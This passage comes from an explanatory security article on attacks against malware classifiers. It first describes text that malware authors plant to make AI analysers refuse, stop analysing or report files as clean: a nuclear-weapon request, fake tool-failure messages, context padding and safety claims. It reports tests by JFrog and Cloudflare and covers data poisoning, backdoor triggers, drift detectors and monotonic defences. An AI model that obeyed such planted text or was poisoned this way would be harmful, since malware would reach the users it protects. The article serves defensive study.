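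StepSecurity (2026) instead read the text as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both companies list the same compromised version of the ensmallen package, so they were probably reading the same text. Cohen examined an npm package from the wider campaign and says that its text contained no request for a benign verdict and would succeed if the model simply stopped. The attackers may have wanted either result, or used different texts in different packages.

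GuardBreaker is a simpler attempt to provoke a refusal. ESET named the technique after finding it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for help building a nuclear weapon, while the code downloads a program that the group uses to install further malware. UAC-0099 has previously passed its victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099's malware checked whether well-known analysis tools were running, so the group was already trying to interfere with analysis.

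An attacker can also try to stop the analysis without mentioning a forbidden subject. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a macOS program that steals data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelOne links the program to North Korea with high confidence. It contains 38 fake system messages that imitate the format an automated analysis tool might use to pass data to a model. The messages report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. An AI agent that took them for real might give up or cut its analysis short.

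As an example of the third method, ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. Socket has described an npm package that used prompt injection, included text meant to trigger safety rules, and flooded the context window. Padding is an old idea, and Help Net Security notes that malware authors deliberately make files larger so that they take longer to inspect.

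These techniques are spreading. Researchers at Cisco Talos traced one piece of text, meant to suppress analysis by an AI-based sandbox, to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text turned up in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed malicious use, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*. Attackers evidently think the text is worth including, but adding it takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

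### Did the hostile text work?

The reports from ESET, SentinelOne, Socket and StepSecurity explain what the text appears to be for, but none tests whether it worked. ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 thought the target's defences might include an AI system, but doesn't report that the target had one or that the comment stopped it. SentinelOne examined its sample without running it. Conventional engines on VirusTotal still missed the file a month after it was uploaded, but probably not because of the fake messages, which were written for language models. Socket shows its own AI scanner flagging a package from the campaign, but that package didn't contain the file with the hostile text.

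In Cohen's test, JFrog gave the same malicious file to several models, using chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a locally run model. Anthropic's Claude refused in every setup. Google's Gemini refused when used through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden malicious code.

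Some of the blocked models had started to give the right answer. Their on-screen responses mentioned the suspicious code and even the planted text before the guardrail replaced them with a refusal. A model better at finding malware would not have solved this problem. However, this test used one file on the services as configured in mid-2026, and Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their guardrails.

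Cloudflare ran a much larger test of text that claims a file is safe. In March 2026, it found a script containing thousands of lines of such claims in several languages. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for disguising internet traffic. They gave the altered scripts to seven models, making 18,400 requests in all.

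The models detected 67.3% of the original scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when the claims made up a tiny share of the file, and rose to about 98–99% when they made up a quarter or more. Cloudflare concludes that a few claims help the attacker but too many expose the attack.

The drop to 53.3% probably exaggerates the effect of the claims. The same comments make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models did badly on large files even without added comments. Cloudflare's results by file size allow a fairer comparison:

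| File size | Scripts | Detected, original | Detected, with a moderate number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, the claims changed the detection rate by at most about 7 percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The average across the seven models was 68% with no claims, 67% with a moderate number and 75% with a very large number. But one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with a moderate number of claims. None of the three most capable models did worse with claims than without them. Claims of safety therefore seem to be a weak attack on most of these models, but a strong one on at least one.

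Irrelevant details affected some verdicts. When the researchers wrote a very large number of claims in Russian instead of English, one model's detection rate rose from 68% to 82%. The malicious code was identical, so this model was relying on a correlation unrelated to what the code does, much as feature-based classifiers do.

File size made a much bigger difference than the claims did. Many of the largest scripts contained big, legitimate code libraries. Some exceeded a model's context window, so the researchers had to cut them short, and the model may never have received the malicious part. Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code in files that fit in the context window. But the researchers didn't place the same malicious code in files of different sizes, so some of the gap between large and small scripts may come from the kinds of abuse that the larger ones contained.

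The test also included no benign scripts, so it didn't measure how many false alarms the models would raise. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. When the number of claims was very large, two of the most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare left malformed answers out when it calculated the 98% and 99% figures, so a scanner that let files through after a malformed answer would catch less than those figures suggest.

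### How well do models find malicious code without hostile text?

An attacker has less need to manipulate a model that often misses malicious code anyway. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of AI agents on compiled programs. The researchers inserted backdoors into open-source network software, such as web servers. A backdoor here is hidden code that gives an attacker access to the machine running the program, unlike the backdoors that data poisoning creates in a model. The agents received the compiled program and standard analysis tools, but no source code. In most tasks they had to find the backdoor and give its exact location.

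The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made little effort to hide the backdoors and said a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily.

One failure involved dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. The researchers added seven lines that let anyone run commands on the machine by sending it a certain network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but concluded that this was probably a normal feature of dnsmasq without checking where the commands came from. The model came up with this explanation even though nothing in the program indicated that the code was safe, so an attacker may be able to evade a model just by making malicious code resemble something the program would normally do.

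The agents also raised false alarms 28% of the time on clean programs, reporting a backdoor or another problem that didn't exist. Many detection tasks allow a rate of only 0.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described a backdoor in the way one server handled its settings, although the source code contained no such backdoor.

Quesma's ranking, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covered 26 models in November 2026, and the best score was still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched that score with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, scored 46% with no false positives at its highest reasoning setting, but only 9% at its default setting. The later GPT-5.4 scored 18% at its highest setting. The unchanged top score may reflect which models Quesma has tested more than a lack of progress, so the ranking is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

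GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. To be reasonably confident that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to check about 3,000 different clean programs without a false alarm. The 49% is also hard to compare with the detection rates of ordinary malware classifiers, because finding a few harmful lines in an otherwise legitimate program is harder than recognising a file that is malicious throughout, and because an agent that correctly suspected a program but named the wrong function failed the task.

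### Why a missing answer can't count as approval

A feature-based classifier normally returns a score for any file the scanner can parse. A language model may return "malicious", "benign" or nothing usable, so the scanner also needs a rule for files without a verdict.

Suppose a model classifies 50 of 100 malicious packages and flags 45 of them, while text planted in the other 50 makes it refuse to answer. If the scanner blocks only packages that the model calls malicious, 55 get through. If it approves only packages that the model calls benign, 5 get through and 50 wait for another check. The model's output is the same in both cases, but under the first rule a refusal helps the attacker as much as a benign verdict.

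Cohen recommends sending refused files to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. ESET advises against letting a single model decide alone, and says a missing answer should lead to further checks. A guardrail may also refuse harmless files that mention weapons or malware, such as some security tools, so these would need checking too. ESET warns that attackers could deliberately steer AI agents towards steps that need human review and exploit the delay. But a delayed package can't do any harm as long as the scanner holds it back.

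Attacks that fill the context window are harder to handle because the model may still give an answer. If it receives only the first part of a file and finds nothing wrong, it returns the same "benign" verdict it would give for a whole file. The scanner therefore has to record whether the model received the whole file, and treat a verdict on part of it as no verdict. Even then, the scanner can't detect that the model received the malicious code but missed it, as happened with some of Cloudflare's large scripts, or found the code but interpreted it as harmless, as happened with dnsmasq.

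## How does data poisoning differ, and when would an attacker need it?

In an evasion attack, the attacker takes the scoring function s as given and looks for a version of the malware that scores below the threshold τ. In data poisoning, the attacker changes s. Let D be the vendor's honest training data and P the files that the attacker slips in. The vendor trains on D and P together and gets a different scoring function, s_P. An attacker who wants to get malware through hopes that

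s_P(φ(x′)) < τ

for malicious files x′ that a model trained on D alone would have flagged. The attacker influences s_P only through P, and has to wait until the vendor trains on it.

### What has to go right for the attacker

The attacker first needs a way to get files into the training data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues describe the usual route in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020). A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and the variety of benign software that customers run is particularly hard to cover. Many vendors therefore take files from shared platforms, where attackers can also upload them.

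The files also need labels that suit the attacker. On these platforms, the labels come from running several antivirus engines on each file, and the attacker doesn't control the engines. Users of the Twitter chatbot Tay faced no such obstacle, because their conversations with it went straight into its training data. According to MITRE ATLAS, users coordinated to feed it racist language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they said, and it began to produce such language unprompted.

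Next, the vendor has to include the attacker's files when it retrains the model. Finally, the model has to learn the planted pattern strongly enough to outweigh all the malware's suspicious features. If the attacker wants to stay hidden, the model also has to keep classifying ordinary files correctly, or the vendor will notice in testing.

The toy model from earlier shows how this can work. Suppose that it has one more feature, a pattern found in hardly any program, with a weight of 0. The attacker adds the pattern to many benign programs, which enter the training data with the correct label. The retrained model treats the pattern as a strong sign of a benign file and gives it a weight of, say, −4.5. The malware with all three suspicious features still has a total of 3.8, so the model flags it. With the pattern added, the total is

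3.8 − 4.5 = −0.7, and σ(−0.7) ≈ 0.33,

so the file passes. This is a clean-label backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The vendor's test files don't contain the trigger, so the model's test results look normal. The video game text that fooled Cylance's model exploited a correlation of the same kind, but there the attackers found the correlation and here they create it.

### Getting harmless files labelled as malware

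Data poisoning may or may not involve wrong labels (MITRE D3FEND, *Poison Training Data*). An attacker who can't alter the labels directly may still fool the engines that assign them. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues did this with Android apps in *Trust Under Siege*. They put a tiny, well-known malicious file inside a benign app, in a place where it never runs. Antivirus engines recognise the file and flag the app. But common feature extractors ignore that part of an app, so the feature vector doesn't change, and a model trained on the app gets a benign program's features with the label "malicious".

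The researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, and every one was flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. They also submitted about 20,000 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding the file. No engine flagged any of these, so repacking can't explain the result. They then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack on their own data.

This kind of poisoning mainly causes false alarms, but it can also let malware through. A vendor that has to keep its false positive rate at 0.1% must raise the threshold when benign files score higher, and so misses more malware. In a training set of about 32,000 apps, 328 mislabelled ones reduced a neural network's detection rate by about 10% at that false positive rate. A similar drop took ten times as many mislabelled apps in a model built from boosted decision trees, the type trained on EMBER.

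An attacker can also use poisoning to target a single program. Lan and colleagues cloned a benign app, altered the clones slightly and labeled them "malicious". In some configurations, five clones, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make the model flag the original app, while its overall performance held up. A dishonest competitor might do this to a rival's app. Evasion wouldn't work here, because the attacker doesn't control the file that the rival's customers download.

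The study applies to anyone who uses antivirus verdicts as training labels, as many researchers and some companies do. It doesn't assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions.

### The VirusTotal case

The best-known report of poisoning outside a laboratory is "VirusTotal Poisoning", which MITRE's catalogue lists as an incident. According to MITRE's early notes, a copy of which is hosted by Hack Liberty, an unusual number of samples from one ransomware family appeared on a popular sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compile time and shared 74% to 98% of their code. Somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn one sample into many variants. Several vendors classified the variants as members of the family, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

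AVID (2023) files the case under "Ingest Poisoning", which fits what the unknown party did to the data, but the evidence doesn't show that any model was affected. The notes credit Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee, and Hack Liberty's copy of them lists no other source. They state that the uploads poisoned models used to identify the family, but don't name a model that retrained on the files or a verdict that changed. It also isn't obvious how the uploader would have benefited, since a classifier trained on hundreds of near-copies of a ransomware sample, all labelled as ransomware, might well become better at detecting it. The case is good evidence that a stranger can flood a shared feed and get automatic labels for files that don't work, but not that anybody has successfully poisoned a malware classifier.

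### Planting a trigger with correct labels

Severi and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by poisoning only benign files, which the engines label correctly. They chose triggers using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a file's score towards malicious or benign. One approach picks influential features and gives them values that are rare or only weakly associated with either class, so that unpoisoned files do little to offset the poisoned ones. The other builds a blended trigger from values that already occur together in many real benign files, which makes it harder to spot because the poisoned files look like ordinary software.

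An attacker who poisoned 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, or 1%, could evade the tree-based model with a trigger of eight features. Of the malware it had previously caught, the model caught on average less than 3% when the files carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1%. Evading a neural network required larger triggers.

Those figures assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign training files. Severi and colleagues could reliably control only 17 of the 2,351 features in a working Windows program. When they limited triggers to those 17, still at 1% poisoning, the tree-based model detected between 56% and 83% of the triggered malware, depending on how they chose the trigger. Their most restricted attacker also had only a fifth of the training data, had to use a surrogate model of a different type, and chose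 a blended trigger. Detection then fell by about 11% at 1% poisoning and about 40% at 4%.

The researchers also added triggers to real files to test whether the files' labels would still be correct. They could add the tree-based model's trigger to 75 of 100 benign programs, and all 75 were still judged benign in a sandbox. Two antivirus scanners also gave the same verdicts on the benign files after modification. Only 47 of 100 malicious programs could be modified and still behaved maliciously in the sandbox. An attacker who can discard the failures would have enough files, but one who needs a particular piece of malware might not be able to use it.

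A trigger that protects any malware leaves a large trace in the model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Jigsaw Puzzle* with a detector trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. The detector scored 0.919 against the blended trigger of Severi and colleagues, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so the researchers designed a backdoor that protects only one family. Programs by the same author tend to share features. The attack searches for a trigger that makes the classifier label a program benign when those features are present but has much less effect when they are absent. It has to balance four aims: with the trigger added, malware from the chosen family should be classified as benign, malware from other families should still be detected, and benign files should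 still be classified as benign, while the trigger itself should be small.

The test used about 150,000 Android apps and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 benign apps in the training set. Across ten families, between 74% and 98% of the chosen family's malware got past the classifier when it carried the trigger. The same triggers let through between 9% and 66% of other families' malware, so some backdoors were much more selective than others. Selectivity was lowest where the chosen family closely resembled other malware. For the three families studied in depth, the backdoor detector scored between 0.52 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing, although it scored 0.96 against an ordinary backdoor in the same kind of classifier.

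The researchers then designed triggers that real apps could carry, using code from benign apps and accounting for the side effects of inserting it. For the same three families, 79% to 93% of the malware with these triggers passed as benign. But these attackers knew the whole training set and the target's design. In a test that ignored side effects, attackers with only a tenth of the training data had success rates from 49% to 95%, depending on the family.

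### The same change used for evasion and for poisoning

These studies show that poisoning can work, but an attacker also wants to know whether it works better than evasion, which is simpler. Yang, Lie and Papernot compared the two directly in August 2026, in the experiment described in the first section. They used one change to the feature vector both to disguise malware and as a trigger in correctly labelled benign files. They tested the same altered malware on the original model and on the retrained one, so the only difference was the poisoned training data.

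The attacker knew 10% of the target's original benign files and 10% of its malware, and computed the change on a surrogate model. The target was a small neural network with two layers of 100 neurons. The attacker could increase feature values but not decrease them.

One dataset, Bodmas, contains Windows programs. The attacker could change only 17 of its 2,381 features, with a cap on the size of the change after all features were scaled to run from 0 to 1. The other, Androzoo, contains Android apps with 16,978 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could switch on only a limited number of them. The table gives the share of malware that the classifier judged benign, averaged over 30 runs, when the surrogate was the same kind of network as the target.

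| Data and limit on the change | Evasion alone | With poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, limit 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, limit 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Bodmas, limit 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.84% |
| Androzoo, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.92% |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

The poisoned training sets contained 1,000 of the attacker's files for Bodmas and 4,000 for Androzoo. Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes, raising the success rate by about 8 percentage points on Bodmas and 16 on Androzoo. Once the attacker could make larger changes, evasion alone succeeded almost every time, so poisoning could add little.

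Those gains required many poisoned files. The researchers had balanced the original training data by repeating malware samples. If that made the two classes equal in size, the attacker's files were about 3% of the new training set for Bodmas and 5% for Androzoo, compared with 0.1% in *Jigsaw Puzzle*. The 4,000 Androzoo files were also nearly all the benign apps the attacker knew.

Poisoning could also make evasion less successful. The researchers also computed changes on a different kind of surrogate, an autoencoder, which compresses each feature vector into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from it. With the smaller of two autoencoders, evasion alone succeeded 92.5% of the time on Bodmas at a limit of 0.5, and poisoning lowered this to 84.7%. Poisoning also lowered the success rate at the other three limits. On Androzoo, however, it helped with every surrogate.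 The paper doesn't explain why the results differ between the two datasets, but an attacker can't count on poisoning to improve an evasion attack that already works.

### What changed when a drift detector was watching

In the same study, the vendor also had a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike the training data for a person to inspect. In most of the tests, an analyst looked at the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection of about 6,200 files for Bodmas or 4,100 for Androzoo. A malicious file therefore had to pass the classifier and also rank as less unusual than those 500.

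One of the two detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder that learns to place files of the same class close together. For each class, it measures a file's distance d from the centre of the class and compares it with m, the median distance for that class's training files:

A = |d − m| / (b · m),

where b is a constant. The file's final score is its lower value of A for the two classes, so a file scores high only if it fits neither. Suppose that m is 2 for benign files and b is 1. A disguised file at distance 3 from the benign centre gets A = 0.5. If a larger disguise moves it to distance 10, A rises to 4 and the file is much more likely to end up in front of an analyst, provided that it doesn't fit the malicious class either.

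Something similar happened in the experiment. Larger changes generally helped malware pass the classifier, but beyond a certain size they reduced overall success because they gave files feature values unlike any in the training data. Success fell more steeply for changes computed on the ordinary neural network than for those computed on an autoencoder, which were directed towards the centre of the benign data from the start.

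The other detector, Transcendent, measures how typical a file is by its distance from the boundary between the classes. A file far over on the benign side counts as typical, even if it is far from every real benign file. When Transcendent used an autoencoder, large changes computed on the ordinary neural network could work better than those computed on autoencoders. Changes that one detector flags may therefore get past the other, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose between them without knowing which detector the vendor uses.

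Adding more poisoned files could also reduce the attack's overall success. The vendor retrains the drift detector too, and its autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart well enough to reconstruct them. According to Yang, Lie and Papernot, there isn't enough room near the benign centre for so many similar files, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further out. In one test on Bodmas with a small detector, the average distance of triggered files from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger detector and the same surrogate, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. A defender therefore can't assume that heavy poisoning will be detectable.

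The study has two limits. First, the researchers changed feature vectors and didn't build working programs. On Androzoo they assumed that an attacker could switch on any feature, which is generous because real changes often have side effects. Second, every file that the vendor added at retraining came from the attacker. A real vendor would also add many files from other sources, including recent malware, and these could weaken the trigger. The poisoning figures are therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to a forecast. The evasion figures don't depend on the second assumption, so a more realistic test would probably reduce the advantage of poisoning.

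### How the two attacks compare

| | Evasion | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker's own malware. A copy of the model, or its verdicts, makes the search easier. | A route into the training data. A backdoor also requires changing the malware. |
| Timing | Works as soon as one variant passes. | Works only after the vendor has trained on the poisoned files. |
| Persistence after retraining | Uncertain. A new model may catch the variant, especially if its training data include similar files labelled malicious. | Can last as long as the poisoned files stay in the training data and honest files don't outweigh them. |
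| Number of victims | Users of any product that the variant gets past. | Users of any model trained on the poisoned files. |
| Visibility | The altered malware reaches the target, where other checks may catch it. | The poisoned files are in the vendor's hands before the attack, but the model behaves normally on ordinary files. |
| Repair | The vendor has to change the model or its features, or rely on other checks. | The vendor can remove the poisoned files and retrain, if it can find them. |

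Evasion is usually the better choice for a criminal who wants to get one piece of malware onto one company's machines. The attacker doesn't have to wait or hope that someone else's data collection picks up poisoned files, and can often test the modified malware before using it. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoning still has to modify the malware, because every file must carry the trigger.

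Poisoning becomes more attractive if the attacker can make only small changes to the malware, as in the Androzoo test with 50 features. It may also suit a group that plans to release many programs over a long period, since one trigger could work for all of them and several vendors may train on the same feed. *Jigsaw Puzzle* offers some evidence that a backdoor can survive training on correctly labelled data. The training set included about two thirds of the chosen family's untriggered malware, correctly labelled, and at least 88% of the triggered malware still evaded detection. But this is a mild test, because the model gets direct evidence against the trigger only once analysts identify triggered malware and add it to the training set with the right label.

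An attacker who wants a security product to block someone else's legitimate program has more reason to use poisoning, because evasion changes only the attacker's own files.

### Why cleaning the data repairs only one of them

In the toy backdoor, the trigger's weight of −4.5 comes entirely from the poisoned files. If the vendor removes them and retrains, the weight returns to about 0, malware carrying the trigger totals 3.8 again, and the model flags it. The original evasion attack on the toy model added eight benign-looking features worth −0.5 each. Those weights come from genuine, correctly labelled programs, so the vendor has no poisoned files to remove, and deleting the genuine programs would take away the evidence the model uses to recognise benign software.

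Severi and colleagues tested the repair on backdoors that used the 17 controllable features. One method used an isolation forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest. When it searched only the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files for the less carefully blended triggers, and after retraining both models caught over 99% of the triggered malware. These triggers therefore had almost no effect on a clean model, and nearly all of the attack's success had come from the poisoned data. The filter also removed between 11,000 and 15,000 unpoisoned benign files, a small part of the 300,000 in the training set.

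For the blended triggers, the same method found only about 200 of the 6,000 poisoned files, and detection stayed about the same or fell slightly. Two other filters found more, but they also discarded between 45,000 and 120,000 unpoisoned files. The blended triggers were weak when limited to 17 features, since both models still detected more than 80% of triggered malware before any cleaning. In these tests, the attacker had to choose between a strong backdoor that the vendor could remove and a weak one that it mostly couldn't.

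Removing the poison would achieve much less against the attack by Yang, Lie and Papernot, because their trigger was already an evasive change. On Bodmas at a limit of 0.25, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with poisoning. If the vendor found every poisoned file and went back to the original model, the same altered malware would still pass 77.7% of the time. At a limit of 0.75, removing the poison would make no difference. A vendor that removes poisoned files should therefore also test whether malware with the trigger still passes.

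### How evasive files can become training data

Evasion can turn into poisoning without any extra work by the attacker. Yang, Chen and colleagues followed a common rule when they labelled their apps benign if no engine on VirusTotal flagged them and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. Under this rule, a malicious file that evades every engine is labelled benign, and the next model trains on it with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker could not have arranged that mislabelling.

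A few evasive files mislabelled as benign would make little difference in a crowded part of feature space. But evasive files made by the same method tend to resemble each other, and they may land where the model has few other examples. Suppose a region contains 40 training files, 30 of them malicious. A model that learns the proportions gives files there a 75% chance of being malicious. If 40 evasive files labelled "benign" are added, the figure drops to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the model now passes every file in the region, including malware it used to catch.

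How easily this happens depends on where the labels come from. A vendor that labeled files using only its own model would be the most exposed, since a malicious file that evaded the model would be labeled benign in the next model's training data. Labels based on many engines are safer, because most evasive files don't get past all of them. Far more than four engines typically still detected the modified malware that Anderson and colleagues uploaded to VirusTotal. Those files would have entered a training set labeled as malware and might have helped the next model catch similar ones.

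Some files get past every engine at first, including those in EMBER2024's challenge set. The zero-detection rule, applied on the first day, would have labelled them all benign. The later rescan that EMBER2024 required gives the engines time to start detecting such files, but a vendor that waits a month also trains on older data. Waiting doesn't help with malware that nobody ever detects, and such malware is hard to count.

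A drift detector can help or hinder the attacker. In the experiment by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the vendor retrains on the most unusual files after a person has checked their labels. Evasive malware would therefore be added to the training set as malware if it looked unusual, but left out if it looked ordinary. Poisoned benign files that look unusual would also be added, because a person will correctly label them benign. An attacker who uses the same trigger for poisoning and evasion needs it to make benign files look unusual before retraining and malware look ordinary afterwards.

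## Which defences work against evasion, and what do they cost?

No published defence stops evasion completely. A vendor can build a model that added content can't fool, but it detects less malware than an ordinary model at the same false positive rate. The vendor can also train the model on an attacker's methods, prove that small changes won't alter a verdict, restrict access to the model or retrain it on the malware that analysts catch. Most of these measures lower the evasion rate until the attacker finds a change that the vendor hadn't prepared for.

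### Models with no benign evidence

Padding malware with benign-looking content works because some features lower the score. In a monotonic model, none do. If x′ has every feature of x and possibly some more, then

s(φ(x′)) ≥ s(φ(x)).

A monotonic model that flags a piece of malware will flag every padded version of it, even if the attacker has a complete copy of the model.

The toy linear model becomes monotonic if the defender sets its negative weights to zero. The bias of −1 can stay, because it is the same for every file. The malware with all three suspicious features then scores 3.8, no matter how many benign-looking features the attacker adds.

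The cost falls on benign programs. Take an installer that has the suspicious feature worth 1.5 and two benign-looking features. The original model gave it

−1 + 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5,

so it passed. Without the negative weights the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the installer becomes a false alarm. The vendor could raise the threshold until it passes again, but then malware whose only visible feature is the one worth 1.5 would pass too. The original model told these two files apart by their benign-looking features, and the monotonic model can't.

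In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested a monotonic classifier on more than a million Windows programs from VirusTotal. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 62% of the malware, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier that could use any feature. They called the difference "the cost of security".

More recent measurements on Android apps vary widely between models. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained classifiers on apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their strongest attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. The table compares ordinary models with monotonic versions. F1, scored from 0 to 100, combines the share of malware caught with the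 share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| The researchers' design, fixed list of features | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% | 0% |
| The researchers' design, any feature (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

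The zeros follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the researchers built the models correctly. The F1 scores are more informative. The neural network lost about two thirds of its score, while MalSets lost a fifth and ended up slightly ahead of the ordinary neural network.

MalSets loses less partly because of how it combines features. It turns each feature of an app, such as a permission the app requests, into a list of 200 numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the highest value from any feature, then takes a weighted sum of these 200 maxima, with no negative weights. If one malicious feature produces a 3 in some position and the attacker adds fifty features that each produce 0.5 there, the maximum is still 3. In an ordinary network, the first layer adds up the features' contributions, so enough benign features can cancel a malicious one.

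MalSets also reads features that didn't exist when it was trained. The other models in the comparison use a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 85% of the distinct features in the later apps had never appeared in the training year. Such gaps are a bigger problem for a monotonic model, because it can't separate a malicious app from a benign one that has all the same visible features and more. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of the malware when the model uses the fixed list and 3% when it can read every feature.

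Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the malware has been through an evasion attack. Without attacks, the ordinary version of the design scores higher than MalSets, 48.1 to 38.4. When the researchers disguised every malicious app and retrained the models on some of the disguised apps, the ordinary version fell to 36.7, just below MalSets. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the model also gave its wrong verdict with high confidence. A vendor that mostly meets undisguised malware would probably do better with the ordinary model, or could run a monotonic model beside it as a second check and accept some extra false alarms.

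### What a monotonic model leaves open

The guarantee covers only additions. In the toy model, an attacker who hides the features worth 2.5 and 1.5 lowers the malware's score to −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so it passes without padding. Microsoft likewise explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. That is harder than padding, since removing the wrong part breaks the program, but malware authors have compressed and encrypted their code for decades. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or obfuscation.

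Earlier work on PDF files found the same weakness. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotonic models with neural networks trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. The monotonic models had better proven accuracy against insertions, but the neural networks held up better when the attacker could make any change.

The features must also be ones that additions to a file can only increase. A count of suspicious function calls qualifies, but byte frequencies like those in EMBER don't, because padding can lower the share of a file that a given byte value takes up. Defenders may therefore have to discard or rework many of the features an ordinary Windows classifier uses. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitably processed features. If so, looking for a robust detector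 amounts to looking for features that an attacker can't lower and that still separate malware from ordinary software. Cylance took a simpler approach in its patch, removing the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Monotonic models can work on behaviour as well as on files. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies one to the log of a program's actions as it runs, so that each new line can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. A malicious program therefore can't lower that probability by doing many harmless things.

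### What the evasion competitions showed

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman and colleagues proposed a similar defence for MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They prevented the network from having negative weights, aiming to ensure that appending content to a file could never lower its score.

A public competition tested the idea the following year. The organisers supplied 50 malicious Windows programs and three models trained on EMBER data: MalConv, its non-negative version and a set of boosted decision trees. Entrants had to modify the programs so that the models classified them as benign, without changing how the programs behaved in a sandbox. In *Shallow Security*, Oliveira, Grégio and colleagues (2019) report that their team, which came second, got all 50 programs past all three models.

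Part of the failure came from the model's design. Appending random data had little effect on the non-negative network, but appending text from benign programs lowered its detection rate, which shouldn't happen in a monotonic model. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces this to MalConv's first layer, which replaces each byte with a learned list of numbers. That layer keeps the network from being monotonic, even if every weight is zero or more. The guarantee holds only if every step from the file to the score preserves it, and MalConv wasn't designed to meet that condition.

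The winning techniques from Oliveira's team concealed the original program from the models as well as adding benign content, so a truly monotonic model might also have missed the modified files.

The non-negative network was unusable even without an attack. When Oliveira and colleagues ran the models on the files of a clean Windows installation, it flagged 87.7% of the programs as malicious. Plain MalConv flagged 71.2%, and the decision trees flagged none. Attackers evaded the non-negative network even though it flagged most harmless programs, which suggests it is a poor defence. A robustness figure can mislead unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

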